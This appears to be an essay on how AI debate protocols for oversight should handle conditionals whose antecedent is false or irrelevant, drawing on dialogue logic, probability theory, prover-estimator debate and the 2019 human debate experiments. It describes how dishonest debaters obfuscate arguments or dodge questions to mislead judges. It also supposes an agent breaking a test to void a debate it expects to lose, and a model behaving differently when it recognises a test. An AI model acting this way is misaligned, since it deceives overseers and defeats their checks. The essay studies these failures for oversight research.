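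The opponent may assert p at move 9 because the proponent asserted it at move 6. The proponent has no defence and loses. Rahman and Rückert give the same play with the roles reversed to prove that the proponent can always win the negation of this claim.

Connexive dialogues still allow everyday vacuous wins, however, because their rules exclude only antecedents that logic alone makes false and consequents that logic alone makes true. According to the paper, ¬p⇒(p⇒q), "if not p, then if p then q", remains valid. If p is "the suite passes" and q is "the patch is safe", the proponent wins as it did under the standard rules, by using the opponent's concession that the suite does not pass. The move ?front doesn't help the opponent, because a suite passing is not contradictory, and ?back doesn't help because "the patch is safe" is not a truth of logic. The spelling correction survives ?back for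 the same reason.

A debate would catch the dead server only if the opponent could appeal to facts, and the debaters would then have to agree which facts to hold fixed. If they hold fixed that the server is off, the suite can't pass and the possibility attack succeeds. But the company could switch it back on, and the proponent might fairly ask why that doesn't count as a possibility.

Holding every fact fixed would be a mistake, because no proponent could then win a debate over a conditional. Only the actual situation would be left, so p would be possible only if it were true, and the possibility attack would become the truth attack. The proponent could meet the difference attack only if q were false. To withstand both attacks, the proponent would need p to be true and q to be false, which is the one case in which the conditional is false.

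Which facts to hold fixed presumably depends on how the overseer will use the verdict. An overseer who plans to apply the rule to later patches should hold the test suite fixed and let the patch vary. The proponent could then survive the difference attack by describing a different patch that is unsafe, but it would also have to defend the rule for patches like that one.

### What connexive rules do to longer arguments

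The connexive conditional also makes it harder to build long arguments from short ones. In ordinary logic, a valid pattern remains valid whatever claims one puts into it. In the connexive game, p⇒p is valid but (q⇒q)⇒(q⇒q) is not, because q⇒q can't be false and so the opponent wins with ?back. Rahman and Rückert can guarantee that a formula stays valid only when one replaces an atomic claim with another atomic claim that doesn't already occur in it. The philosopher Stephen Read pointed out to them that, by Alfred Tarski's definition, a system with this defect isn't logic. They replied that what to call it was a matter of choice. In AI debate, the defect would mean that a debater could not reuse a winning pattern of argument without checking it again for each new claim.

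Chaining two claims the proponent can win also no longer guarantees a claim it can win. The proponent can always win ¬p⇒(p⇒q), and the paper shows how to win (p⇒q)⇒¬(p⇒¬q), "if p leads to q, then p does not lead to not q". Chaining the two would give ¬p⇒¬(p⇒¬q), but the opponent has a winning strategy against that claim under the same rules. The opponent asserts ¬p and then p⇒¬q, and the proponent can't find a contradiction because the two are consistent. For example, a suite may be failing now and may also be one that would pass only on an unsafe patch. Alama and Uckelman found comparable failures after small changes to the standard rules.

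### Using the antecedent

Relevance logic supports the use attack. In a textbook proof of "if p then q", one assumes p, derives q and then discharges the assumption, so the finished proof no longer depends on it. The standard rules let one discharge an assumption even if the derivation never used it. Relevance logicians forbid this, so they reject p→(q→p), whose standard proof assumes q but never uses it.

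The use attack would turn the ban into a move in the debate. Rückert suggests something similar in the introduction to his thesis, where he imagines one player challenging the other to show, in a subdialogue, that a statement meets some criterion of relevance. He does not work out the rules of that subdialogue, and the main difficulty is defining "use".

A proponent can make an idle premise look used. If it has assumed both p and q, it can join them into "p and q" and then extract p again. When the opponent asks where the argument uses q, the proponent points to the joining. The use attack must therefore allow the opponent to reply by removing this detour. The shortened argument reaches p without q, so the opponent wins. The reply must keep to the proponent's own argument, though. Otherwise the opponent could win by finding any proof of the consequent that avoids the antecedent, even if the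 proponent had shown a good link between the two.

Rückert quotes a medieval argument that is harder to block, from Alexander Neckam, who wrote around 1200. If Socrates is a man and is not a man, then he is a man. If he is a man, he is a man or a stone. But he is also not a man, so he is a stone. The conclusion is absurd, yet the argument uses both halves of the antecedent, and the opponent can't leave either out. Relevance logicians usually object to the last step, arguing that someone whose only ground for "a man or a stone" was "a man" can't combine it with "not a man".

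A proponent could defend the dead server rule in the same way. Suppose the suite passes. Then either the suite passes or the patch is safe. The log shows that the suite does not pass, so the patch is safe. This argument uses p at a definite step, so without a restriction like the relevance logicians', the use attack would fail in exactly the kind of case it is meant for.

A definition that is too strict causes the opposite problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the standard game for (p∧q)→p, "if p and q, then p", move by move. The opponent attacks by asserting "p and q", and the proponent asks for the left half, p, and repeats it, without ever asking for q. Rahman argues that this short play explains the inference better than one in which the proponent asks for both halves, because q doesn't help explain why the inference works. A rule that required the proponent to use q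 would make the argument worse.

A 1998 paper by Rahman and Rückert, which Rückert also reprints, sets a strict standard, under which a valid formula counts as relevant only if its validity depends on every part of it. The test is to replace a single occurrence of a letter with a new letter. If the formula remains valid, that occurrence was redundant. The test rejects (r∧q)→r, since it is valid whatever q is. It also rejects p→(p∨q), the step from a claim to a weaker "or" claim.

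The paper describes three ways of relaxing the standard:

- The proponent must exploit everything that the opponent's moves make available, but need not use all its own possible defences. Then (p∧¬p)→q and p→(p∨q) become acceptable again.
- The proponent must use all its own possible defences, but need not exploit everything that the opponent offers. Then (p∧q)→p becomes acceptable again.
- The proponent must use every atomic claim the opponent states, attack every attackable statement and answer every attack, but may stop at one half of an "and" or an "or".

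Rahman and Rückert found the last version the most interesting. They expected it to come closer to the standard relevance logics of Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, but left the details for later work. It would also suit AI debate best, since it accepts "if p and q, then p" without letting the proponent ignore the opponent's concession entirely.

Even the standard systems can accept a conditional whose antecedent is not needed. The 1998 paper notes that Anderson and Belnap accept (p→q)→((q→p)→(q→p)), although its consequent has the form "if A then A" and holds without the antecedent. Rahman and Rückert read Anderson and Belnap's laboured defence of the formula as a sign that they found it an unwelcome side effect.

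### Irrelevant premises and off-topic moves

Philosophers have also asked whether a dialogue should allow irrelevant premises. In *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism*, French adopts Catarina Dutilh Novaes's "built-in opponent" account of deduction, on which rules of inference reflect the rules of a specialised dialogue between participants with opposite goals. Prover tries to show that a conclusion follows from some premises, and Skeptic looks for a gap. The rule that matters for vacuous wins is weakening. If C follows from A, then under weakening C also follows from A and B together, whatever B is.

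*A dialogical analysis of structural rules* (Dutilh Novaes, 2013) argues that the merits of weakening depend on the purpose of the dialogue. If the only aim is to beat the opponent, irrelevant statements are useful because they keep the opponent from seeing where the argument is going. Dutilh Novaes finds this tactic in Aristotle's *Topics*. If the aim is to explain why the conclusion follows, irrelevant statements get in the way. She observes that Aristotle's own theory of the syllogism, which some scholars link to his theory of scientific explanation, restricts weakening.

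She and Rohan French developed the point in *Paradoxes and Structural Rules From a Dialogical Perspective* (2018), which Rahman (2022) quotes at length in *Dialogical Insights on Structural Rules*. They see no reason to restrict weakening on Skeptic's side, since someone who has granted A and B, and must therefore grant C, can't avoid C by granting D as well. On Prover's side, they distinguish adversarial dialogues, where Prover may overload Skeptic with irrelevant premises, from cooperative ones, where Prover wants Skeptic to understand.

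In AI debate, the debaters are adversaries, but the overseer wants to learn something that will still be useful after the debate. The scoring alone gives a proponent no reason to drop an irrelevant antecedent, so the rules would have to supply one. Rahman doubts that the contrast between adversarial and cooperative games explains much. He says a Prover who keeps to relevant moves may be cooperating, but may equally be submitting to a tougher test that Skeptic has imposed. The use attack is an example of such a test.

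A reader of the 2013 essay suggested that irrelevant premises might hurt the debater who uses them, because they give the opponent more to attack. Dutilh Novaes answered that in Aristotle's format the questioner doesn't have to defend premises once the other side has granted them. The reader's point applies to AI debate when a debater asserts an irrelevant premise as fact, because the debater then takes on the risk of defending it. But when the premise is the antecedent of a conditional, Dutilh Novaes's answer applies, because the standard rules make the opponent assert the premise and the proponent runs no risk.

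Rahman has a different objection to the 2018 paper. Weakening adds a premise to an argument that already reaches its conclusion, so he doesn't see what a distraction could still achieve. He would rather leave the weakening rule as it is and have the players state their reasons. In his version of the game, each claim carries a label that records its source. If the opponent grants "A and B" and calls its reason z, the proponent can defend A with the label "the left half of z". Adding an irrelevant premise C doesn't change the label, so the label still shows what the conclusion depends on.

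Rahman illustrates this with an off-topic move. The proponent claims that A follows from "A and B". The opponent grants "A and B" as required, but then also grants "not both A and B" without being asked. The proponent has two winning replies. It can ignore the extra concession and answer with the left half of z, as before. Or it can use the two concessions to force the opponent into a contradiction, but then the label on A records only that the opponent gave up at that move. Rahman considers the second reply less informative because it doesn't supply a reason for A. He describes rules that would make the proponent give an ordinary reason whenever it has one, or that would ban "you gave up" as a reason.

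Labels like these would expose both versions of the vacuous win in the test-suite example without any new attack. In the dead server case, the proponent's defence of "the patch is safe" would be labelled "you gave up". In the spelling case, the label would mention the comment but not the tests. An overseer could then accept both wins and still know not to keep the sentence as a rule. However, the labels record only where a reason came from, so a bad reason that mentions the tests would look much like a good one.

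### The attacks on five claims

Five claims bring out the differences between the attacks:

- **Dead server.** "If the suite passes, the patch is safe", when the patch has a security hole and the suite can't pass.
- **Proof by contradiction.** "If √2 is a fraction, then some fraction in lowest terms has an even top and an even bottom."
- **Simplification.** "If p and q, then p", where p and q are ordinary claims that could both be true.
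- **Spelling correction.** "If the suite passes, the patch is safe", when the patch changes only a comment.
- **Causal claim.** "If the disk fills up, the server crashes", said when the disk is half empty.

The table gives the result of each attack if the proponent plays well. The debaters hold the patch and the state of the test suite fixed, but how full the disk is can vary. They follow the relevance logicians' restriction on "or", and the proponent can use one half of an "and" without using the other.

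| Claim | Link between p and q | Possibility attack | Difference attack | Use attack | Truth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead server | no | proponent loses | proponent wins | proponent loses | proponent loses |
| Proof by contradiction | yes | **proponent loses** | proponent wins | proponent wins | **proponent loses** |
| Simplification | yes | proponent wins | proponent wins | proponent wins | depends on the facts |
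| Spelling correction | no | proponent wins | proponent loses | proponent loses | proponent wins if the suite passes |
| Causal claim | yes | proponent wins | proponent wins | proponent wins | **proponent loses** |

The bold entries are cases in which an attack defeats a proponent who has shown a real link. The result for the dead server is odd because the proponent can defend "if the suite passes, the patch is safe" by admitting that the patch is unsafe. It survives the difference attack by describing a situation in which the patch is unsafe, and it can use the actual situation.

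The possibility attack blocks proof by contradiction because such a proof starts from something that can't be true. If √2 were a fraction, we could write it in lowest terms as m/n, with m² = 2n². Then m would be even, say 2k, which gives n² = 2k², so n would be even too and m/n would not be in lowest terms. Every step depends on the antecedent and is logically valid, yet the opponent wins by pointing out that √2 is not a fraction. Arguments about safety often have the same form. A proponent may argue that if an intruder had reached the server, the log would contain an entry, and that since there is no entry, there was no intruder. If the debaters have agreed on the log, the opponent can use the proponent's conclusion to show that the antecedent is impossible.

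A designer could avoid much of this damage by allowing the possibility attack only when the conditional is itself the question under debate. This would exempt the conditional in a typical proof by contradiction, where it is only a step towards another conclusion and vacuity usually does no harm. The exemption would not help a proponent when the mathematical conditional is the question under debate, and it could allow the overseer to be misled if a later debate used an exempt step as a general rule.

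The difference attack also defeats some good claims, although none of the five is among them. One example is "if every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, there are infinitely many primes". Euclid's argument uses this antecedent to show that if you multiply the primes on any finite list together and add 1, the result must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The proponent can point to the step that uses the antecedent, but can't describe a situation with only finitely many primes, and so loses. Any conditional with a mathematical theorem as its consequent would lose for the same reason. The attack would also defeat the release-checklist claim that a harmless patch is safe if the tests pass.

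The truth attack changes the claim under debate from "if p then q" to "p and q". To withstand both it and the standard attack, the proponent has to establish p and then q, so the proponent can win only in the first row of the truth table, where both are true. That would defeat the purpose of many conditionals in oversight. People want to know before the alarm sounds whether someone will respond to it, and a debater who had to set off the alarm first could not tell them in time. The attack also doesn't stop every vacuous win. If the suite passes on the spelling correction, the proponent can prove both halves separately without showing any connection between them.

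Only the use attack, together with the two assumptions about "or" and "and", separates the linked claims from the unlinked ones in all five cases. It is easier to apply to a proof than to a causal claim. A program can trace which assumptions a formal proof uses, but the proponent of the causal claim has to describe a mechanism, for example that the server writes a log entry for each request and stops if it can't write one. The opponent may doubt that the server stops. A proponent who defends the test-suite rule by saying that passing tests show the code is secure has also used the antecedent, even if the tests are poor.

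The opponent then has to attack the step itself. But that step is another conditional, "if the tests pass, the code is secure", so the opponent can again ask where the antecedent is used. An honest opponent would stop once the answers were good enough, but a dishonest one could keep asking to use up the proponent's turns. The rules can require the proponent to name a step, but eventually either the opponent must accept a step or someone else must decide that it is sound.

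## The view that a false antecedent should void the debate

On the standard reading, evidence that p is false helps the debater who asserts "if p then q". On the third view of vacuous wins, it should help neither side, because the debaters are arguing about q on the supposition that p is true. If p turns out false, there is nothing left to decide. In the dead server example, the log of failed tests would end the debate without a winner.

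Philosophers and probability theorists have developed this reading of conditionals since the 1930s. The rules below adapt their work because no published protocol for AI debate seems to void a debate when the antecedent is false. The closest protocol is prover-estimator debate, in which one debater only estimates probabilities.

### Supposition and called-off bets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces much of the probabilistic work on conditionals to a passage by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, published in 1931. Ramsey imagines two people who argue about whether q will happen if p does, and who both doubt p. They add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis, a procedure philosophers call the Ramsey test. Ramsey adds that "if p, q" and "if p, not q" are in a sense contradictories, and that the two people's degrees of belief in q given p become void if p turns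 out false. On his account, a debater could not use the same log of test failures to win both "if the suite passes, the patch is safe" and "if the suite passes, the patch is unsafe".

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made the idea precise in the 1930s using bets. A bet on q conditional on p wins when both are true and loses when p is true and q is false. When p is false, the bookmaker calls off the bet and returns the stake.

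| Outcome | Bet on q if p | Bet on the material conditional |
|---|---|---|
| p true, q true | wins | wins |
| p true, q false | loses | loses |
| p false | stake returned | **wins** |

The fair price of the called-off bet is the conditional probability of q given p, written P(q\|p). Suppose a ticket costs c and pays 1 if it wins. The buyer gains 1 − c when p and q are both true, loses c when p is true and q is false, and otherwise breaks even. The ticket is fair if P(p and q) × (1 − c) = P(p and not q) × c, which gives c = P(p and q) / P(p). If P(p) = 0, the formula divides by zero and gives no fair price.

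The American philosopher Ernest Adams applied this to ordinary speech in the 1960s. According to Adams's thesis, a speaker may assert "if p then q" to the extent that P(q\|p) is high. Researchers dispute whether people assess conditionals this way, and Sikorski (2022), in *Rethinking the Acceptability and Probability of Indicative Conditionals*, argues that experiments do not support the thesis well. But the thesis doesn't have to describe what people do to serve as a standard for oversight.

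### A conditional with probability 0.96 or 0.2

The two readings differ most when p is unlikely. Take the claim "if the model gets network access, it will stay within its instructions". Suppose the model has a 5 per cent chance of getting access and, if it does, a 20 per cent chance of staying within its instructions.

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| access, stays within instructions | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 |
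| access, breaks instructions | 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 |
| no access | 0.95 |

The material conditional is false only if the model gets network access and breaks its instructions, so its probability is 0.96. The conditional probability is 0.2. The opposite claim, "if the model gets network access, it will break its instructions", has a probability of 0.99 as a material conditional and a conditional probability of 0.8. A judge who used the material reading would think both claims almost certain, and would side with whichever debater was assigned to assert one.

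The probability of the material conditional exceeds P(q\|p) by (1 − P(p)) × (1 − P(q\|p)), which here is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If the developers made network access even rarer, for example with a probability of 0.01, the probability of the material conditional would rise to 0.992 even though the model behaved no better.

### Lewis's triviality result

David Lewis proved in 1976 that "if p then q" can't state a fact whose probability is P(q\|p), as Robert Stalnaker had proposed in 1970. If Stalnaker had been right, debaters could argue about that fact as they argue about any other, and the judge could rule it true or false.

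A fair die shows the problem. The probability of a six given an even number is 1/3. Suppose some statement C has that probability and keeps matching the conditional probability whatever we learn. If we learn that the die landed on six, the conditional probability becomes 1, so C must become certain. If we learn that it didn't, the probability of C must fall to 0. The chance of a six is 1/6, so before we learn either, the probability of C must be 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0 = 1/6, which contradicts the 1/3 we assumed. The same steps work for any p that is compatible with both q and its negation, and they always give P(q\|p) = P(q). The matching statement could therefore exist only if p never made any difference to q, which is why people call this a triviality result.

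*Tenable conditionals* quotes James Joyce's verdict that the idea is "the most comprehensibly refuted thesis in philosophy". One can resist the proof, for example by denying that the match must survive new information, but later proofs raise problems even for a single state of belief. Adams's own response was to treat a conditional as a way of expressing how probable q is on the supposition that p, and not as a statement with its own probability.

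Lewis's result rules out a simple repair that keeps the debate's true-or-false verdicts and changes only the meaning of "if". It doesn't count against called-off bets, which have a third outcome besides winning and losing, and a judge can still estimate P(q\|p).

A third outcome makes it harder to combine claims. In de Finetti's logic, an "and" is true if both halves are true, false if either is false, and void otherwise. The release checklist described earlier asks whether a patch is safe if the tests pass and whether it is safe if they fail. The tests can't both pass and fail, so one of the two answers is always void. A proponent could therefore never win the checklist as a whole, even after proving that the patch was harmless.

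### Two rules for debate

The simplest version of the rule adds a check of p to the end of an ordinary debate. The debaters argue about q assuming p, and someone then checks whether p is true. If it is, the judge's decision on q determines the reward. If p is false, neither debater is rewarded.

In the other version, each debater states an estimate of P(q\|p), and if p comes true, the developers score the estimates against what happened to q. A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if q is true and 0 if it is false. If the real conditional probability is c, a debater who states x can expect a penalty of c(1 − c) + (x − c)² when p comes true, which is lowest when x = c. The debaters can still play a zero-sum game, with each receiving the other's penalty minus its own. Voiding the debate when p is false lowers the expected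 penalty, but c is still the best answer, provided that neither debater can influence p.

Both versions handle the dead server, since the suite never passes and the proponent never wins, but they don't handle the spelling correction. If the suite passes, the debate goes ahead and the proponent wins without mentioning the tests, because the patch is safe. P(q\|p) is also close to 1 in that case, because q is almost certain with or without p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition in which some theories treat a conditional as expressing a probabilistic dependence between p and q. A debate rule based on this idea could compare P(q\|p) with P(q\|not p), but the developers would then need results from cases where p is true and cases where it is false.

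### What voiding costs

A void debate gives the debaters no reward to learn from. With a 5 per cent chance of network access, a thousand debates about the model's behaviour would produce about fifty rewards. A debater who answered 0.96 instead of 0.2 would receive an extra penalty of about 0.58 whenever access occurred, but only about 0.03 per debate on average, so the pressure to correct the mistake would be weak. The rewards would also come mostly from debates whose antecedents are often true, while many of the conditionals that matter most for safety are about rare events.

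Void debates also need careful record-keeping, because a missing penalty is easy to confuse with a penalty of zero. Guan and Hou (2026) ran into this problem with the untrained baseline in *When Debate Fails*, which found that small models trained by prover-estimator debate did not learn to reason truthfully. A few episodes seemed to have a perfect Brier score, but the model had not stated a valid probability to score, so the average error looked lower than it was.

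The rule also gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to prefer antecedents that never come true. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a void debate 0. A proponent whose claim has P(q\|p) = 0.2 has an expected score of −0.6 if p is true. If p has only a 5 per cent chance of being true, the expected score is −0.03, and if the proponent adds conditions until p never happens, it is 0. For example, the proponent might claim only that the model will behave if it gets network access during a power cut on a public holiday. An overseer could prevent this by choosing the conditionals, but an AI agent that can act on the world might still make p false. For example, an agent that expected to lose a debate about its patch could make p false by breaking a test.

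Even without such tampering, much of the debate may shift from q to p. A debater who is losing on q can still avoid a loss by persuading the judge that p is false, so the judge has to be reliable about both.

The last difficulty is that when p is false, nobody can observe whether q would have been true. Developers could make p true on purpose, for instance by giving the model network access in a sealed test environment. But the model may behave differently if it recognises the test, and making p true does not provide the same evidence as finding that it is true. For example, if a test suite usually fails on unsafe patches, a pass is evidence that a patch is safe, but not if someone made the suite pass by deleting the failing tests.

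Overseers who know that p is false may still want to ask what would have happened if it had been true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on conditionals uses an example from Adams to show that this differs from asking what is the case if p is true. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but can still reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." The Ramsey test, in which one adds a supposition to what one already believes, suits the first sentence. Assessing the second requires setting aside some of what one knows about the killing. An engineer who reads the log might ask a question of this second kind, such as whether the patch would have been safe if the suite had passed, and a void verdict doesn't answer it.

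The rule handles proofs by contradiction worst. A claim that begins "if √2 is a fraction" has an antecedent that can't be true, so the rule would void every debate about it, however good the proof. P(q\|p) is undefined here too.

### Prover-estimator debate step by step

Estimates can still be useful when nobody observes the outcome of most claims, if the rules penalize a debater for inconsistency. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol that does this. The protocol is meant to solve the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the false one.

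Their example is a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take any computer impractically long. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false, but in earlier forms of debate it has to identify an interval that contains a factor, which it can't do.

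In the new protocol, the prover, Alice, makes the argument, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part is.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw using Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
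3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims. A trusted random draw turns these into true-or-false answers, and a fixed recombination rule works out whether the claim is true given those answers.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. Bob loses whatever she gains.
5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and the debate continues with that subclaim. The stakes grow by a constant factor each round.
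6. At the lowest level a human judge answers the question, and Alice's reward depends on the gap between the judge's answer and Bob's last estimate.

Suppose Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0.2, then gives subclaim probabilities that imply it is 0.9. If Alice said "too low", she can expect to win 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 of that round's stake. To defend a false estimate, Bob must keep giving false ones until he contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him. An honest Alice then wins back more than she has lost, because the stakes grow.

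In the primes example, Bob can spread his doubt evenly over the intervals. Alice knows that he is slightly wrong about each one, but she can't tell where the factor is, so she gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice commits to, some Bob with not much more computing power can give estimates that she can't distinguish, on average, from the truth.

### Are Bob's estimates conditional?

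In the 2025 protocol, Bob's estimate for each subclaim is conditional on the answers already drawn for earlier ones. Suppose exactly one of ten intervals contains a factor. If Bob gave each interval a 90 per cent chance of being empty and the draws were independent, all ten would come out empty about 35 per cent of the time, contradicting his own view that the number isn't prime. With conditional estimates, he can give 9/10 for the first, 8/9 for the second if the first came out empty, then 7/8, and so on down to 0 for the last, so the ten draws never all come out empty.

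In a version dated July 2026, Bob gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of answers. When Alice picks a subclaim, the next round starts from its marginal probability, which is its overall probability whatever the other answers are. In that version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their earlier definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, was an error. One weakness of such a definition is that it overlooks errors that come in clusters. Bob might give a 95 per cent chance that all the subclaims are true and a 5 per cent chance that all are false. Each marginal probability is then only 5 points below certainty, but once the first answer comes out false, his conditional estimates for all the others drop to 0.

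Neither version voids the debate when the antecedent is false. Suppose the recombination rule is the material conditional, the first subclaim (p) is that the model gets network access, and the second (q) is that it stays within its instructions. Bob may correctly estimate that q has only a 20 per cent chance if p is true. But the draw makes p false 95 times in 100, and each time the rule returns "true". To stay consistent, Bob has to give the whole conditional a probability of 0.96. The protocol uses P(q\|p) but still produces the answer that the third view was meant to avoid.

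Neither version penalises unrelated subclaims. If p has no bearing on q, Bob gives q the same probability whether p is true or false. In the later version, if Alice takes q into the next round, she takes P(q) with it, so the supposition that p is true drops out. To keep it, a designer would have to write it into the subclaim ("given network access, the model stays within its instructions"), and the judge at the bottom of the debate would face the same hypothetical as before.

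### Stability

The protocol works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the main claim. In the 2025 definition, changing every estimate by less than some amount ε must change the probability of the main claim by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. An argument with 99 subclaims that must all be true is far from stable. Bob could lower each estimate by one percentage point, claim that no two subclaims are ever false together, and so reduce the probability of the conclusion from 1 to 0.01. Alice would know that Bob was wrong, but his estimate for any subclaim she picked would be off by only one percentage point.

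Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument can be made stable if every judgement it depends on is settled by a majority vote over enough independent pieces of evidence. The protocol cannot check that the evidence is independent, so ten reports that copy one mistaken source would look like ten pieces of evidence.

If an argument is unstable, a dishonest Alice still can't gain from it on average, but an honest Alice may get nothing. Buhl and colleagues describe this as the protocol returning no answer, and add that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened for a large share of questions. Voiding a debate when p is false likewise avoids some false verdicts but leaves the overseer without an answer where one may be needed.

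### The instance-optimal protocol

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of stable problems that doesn't use Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a preset limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judge decides the last one.

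Their example is a claim that holds if most of the papers in a field support it. If Alice says that two thirds do, but the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob samples a paper from her two thirds and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a misdescribed one, so the sensitivity is 4. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake could overturn it, and Bob can object that the argument is too fragile. Mathematicians call this measure fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to stability in the corrected sense.

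Prover-estimator debate assumes that an honest Alice's argument is stable. This protocol also requires stability, but Bob tests for it in every round, using the answers Alice has claimed, and Alice loses if she fails the test. If the limit is ρ and the debate has d levels, Bob catches a false main claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1 in 64 for a limit of 4 and three levels. Repeating the debate can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1. This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only put questions to the human judge, without knowing how the judge reaches answers, can do substantially better on the same argument, so they call their protocol instance-optimal.

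The sensitivity test does not detect vacuous conditionals. A material conditional with subclaims p and q is true in three cases, for which the definition gives the following results.

| Alice's answer on p | Alice's answer on q | Errors that would make the conditional false | Sensitivity | Subclaim Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | q alone | 1 | q |
| false | true | p and q together | 1 | either |
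| false | false | p alone | 1 | p |

A sensitivity of 1 is the lowest possible for a rule whose result depends on its subclaims. "p and q" has a sensitivity of 2 when both are true, so a vacuous conditional passes more easily than a plain statement that both halves are true. In the dead server example, Alice says that the suite doesn't pass and that the patch isn't safe. Bob has to pick the first subclaim, and the judge looks at the log and agrees with Alice.

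The only chance to object comes earlier, when the recombination rule is chosen. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify that the rule gives the right answer to the main claim whenever the subclaims are answered correctly. The material conditional fails that requirement if the overseer wanted to know whether passing the tests is a sign of safety, but a person has to notice the failure.

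## The view that the judge should decide what counts as support

If an opponent can keep asking what p has to do with q, someone eventually has to decide which answers are good enough. On the fourth view of vacuous wins, the judge does this, and the rules don't define support. The opponent says in ordinary words that the proponent's argument is beside the point, the proponent replies, and the judge decides who is right.

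Barnes and colleagues worked out the most detailed rules of this kind in 2019, using people in place of AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued about it before a judge who didn't. One defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. A typical puzzle asks how the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

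The team began with free discussion, which didn't work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or steered the discussion away from weak points. So the team added rules about what each debater had to answer, but still let the judge decide whether an answer was any good.

### The 2019 rules

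Each round begins with one debater defending a claim and the other defending an objection to it.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims and, together with the claim or objection it supports, can't exceed 250 characters.
2. Each debater writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters in total. An objection can target one supporting claim or the structure of the whole argument.
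3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections it has received. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument.
4. If any objection is still in dispute, the debaters start a new round about it, and whoever wins that round wins the debate. A depth limit, which falls by one each round, keeps the debate from going on forever.
5. When nothing is in dispute or the limit reaches zero, the judge decides whether the claim plus the objection is "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. If it is, the debater who raised the objection wins.

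Under the last rule, a true claim can lose, because the judge can accept that a conditional is true and still find that the opponent has added something the overseer needs to know. In logicians' dialogue games, by contrast, a proponent who has met every permitted attack on "if p then q" wins.

### An objection of irrelevance, round by round

Suppose the debaters dispute "If the test suite passes, the patch is safe" in the dead server example, where the patch has a security hole. The proponent offers three supporting claims, which fit easily into 250 characters: one test contacts a server that no longer runs, the suite therefore never passes, and a conditional with a false antecedent is true. The opponent can't honestly deny the first two claims, and the third is textbook logic. The opponent therefore objects to the structure of the argument: "This shows that the suite can't pass. It gives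 no reason to think a patch that passed would be safe."

If the proponent concedes, the judge compares the claim alone with the claim plus the objection. An overseer who hears only the claim may use it as a rule for accepting patches, but one who also hears the objection knows not to. The opponent should therefore win without having to assert that the suite passes.

If the proponent challenges the objection, the two next debate whether the log of failures supports the claim. The proponent could appeal to the truth table again, and the opponent could reply that the overseer wants to know which patches to accept once somebody repairs the failing test. Or the proponent could abandon the log and argue that the tests cover the code where a security hole would be. That would be a real link between p and q, which the opponent could dispute on the facts.

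In the spelling correction example, the result depends on what the verdict is for. The proponent argues that the patch changes only a comment, and the opponent objects that the tests play no part in the argument. The objection helps an overseer who wants a rule for later patches. But if the verdict is for a release checklist that covers only this patch, the proponent has already shown everything necessary, and the judge can let the win stand. The judge can also protect a good proof by contradiction that some formal extra attacks would defeat. For example, anyone who follows the proof that √2 is irrational can see that "but √2 isn't a fraction" is no objection to it.

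However, the debaters may never get to the question of relevance. The rules don't say which of several challenged objections to pursue, and to be cautious Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose. Suppose the opponent adds a second, weaker objection, that the company might switch the server back on. The proponent can challenge both objections and choose the one about the server, and the whole debate then depends on the company's plans. In a research forum post, *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) asked how judges should handle disputes within a debate. Christiano confirmed in reply that under the 2019 rules the judge ignores the original disagreement once a new round begins. He added that the team's newer rules would return the debaters to the original claim afterwards and penalise a debater who had made an indefensible claim about it.

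### What the judge should assume

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then accept anything both debaters agree on, and should rule against a debater who has clearly lied or misled. Finding one lie is much easier than weighing two long arguments about unfamiliar physics. Both debaters may in fact be lying. But if judges favour honesty over every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is still the best way to play, and it doesn't matter how they judge a debate between two liars. The researchers did worry that, in training, a debater might get no reward for becoming somewhat less dishonest.

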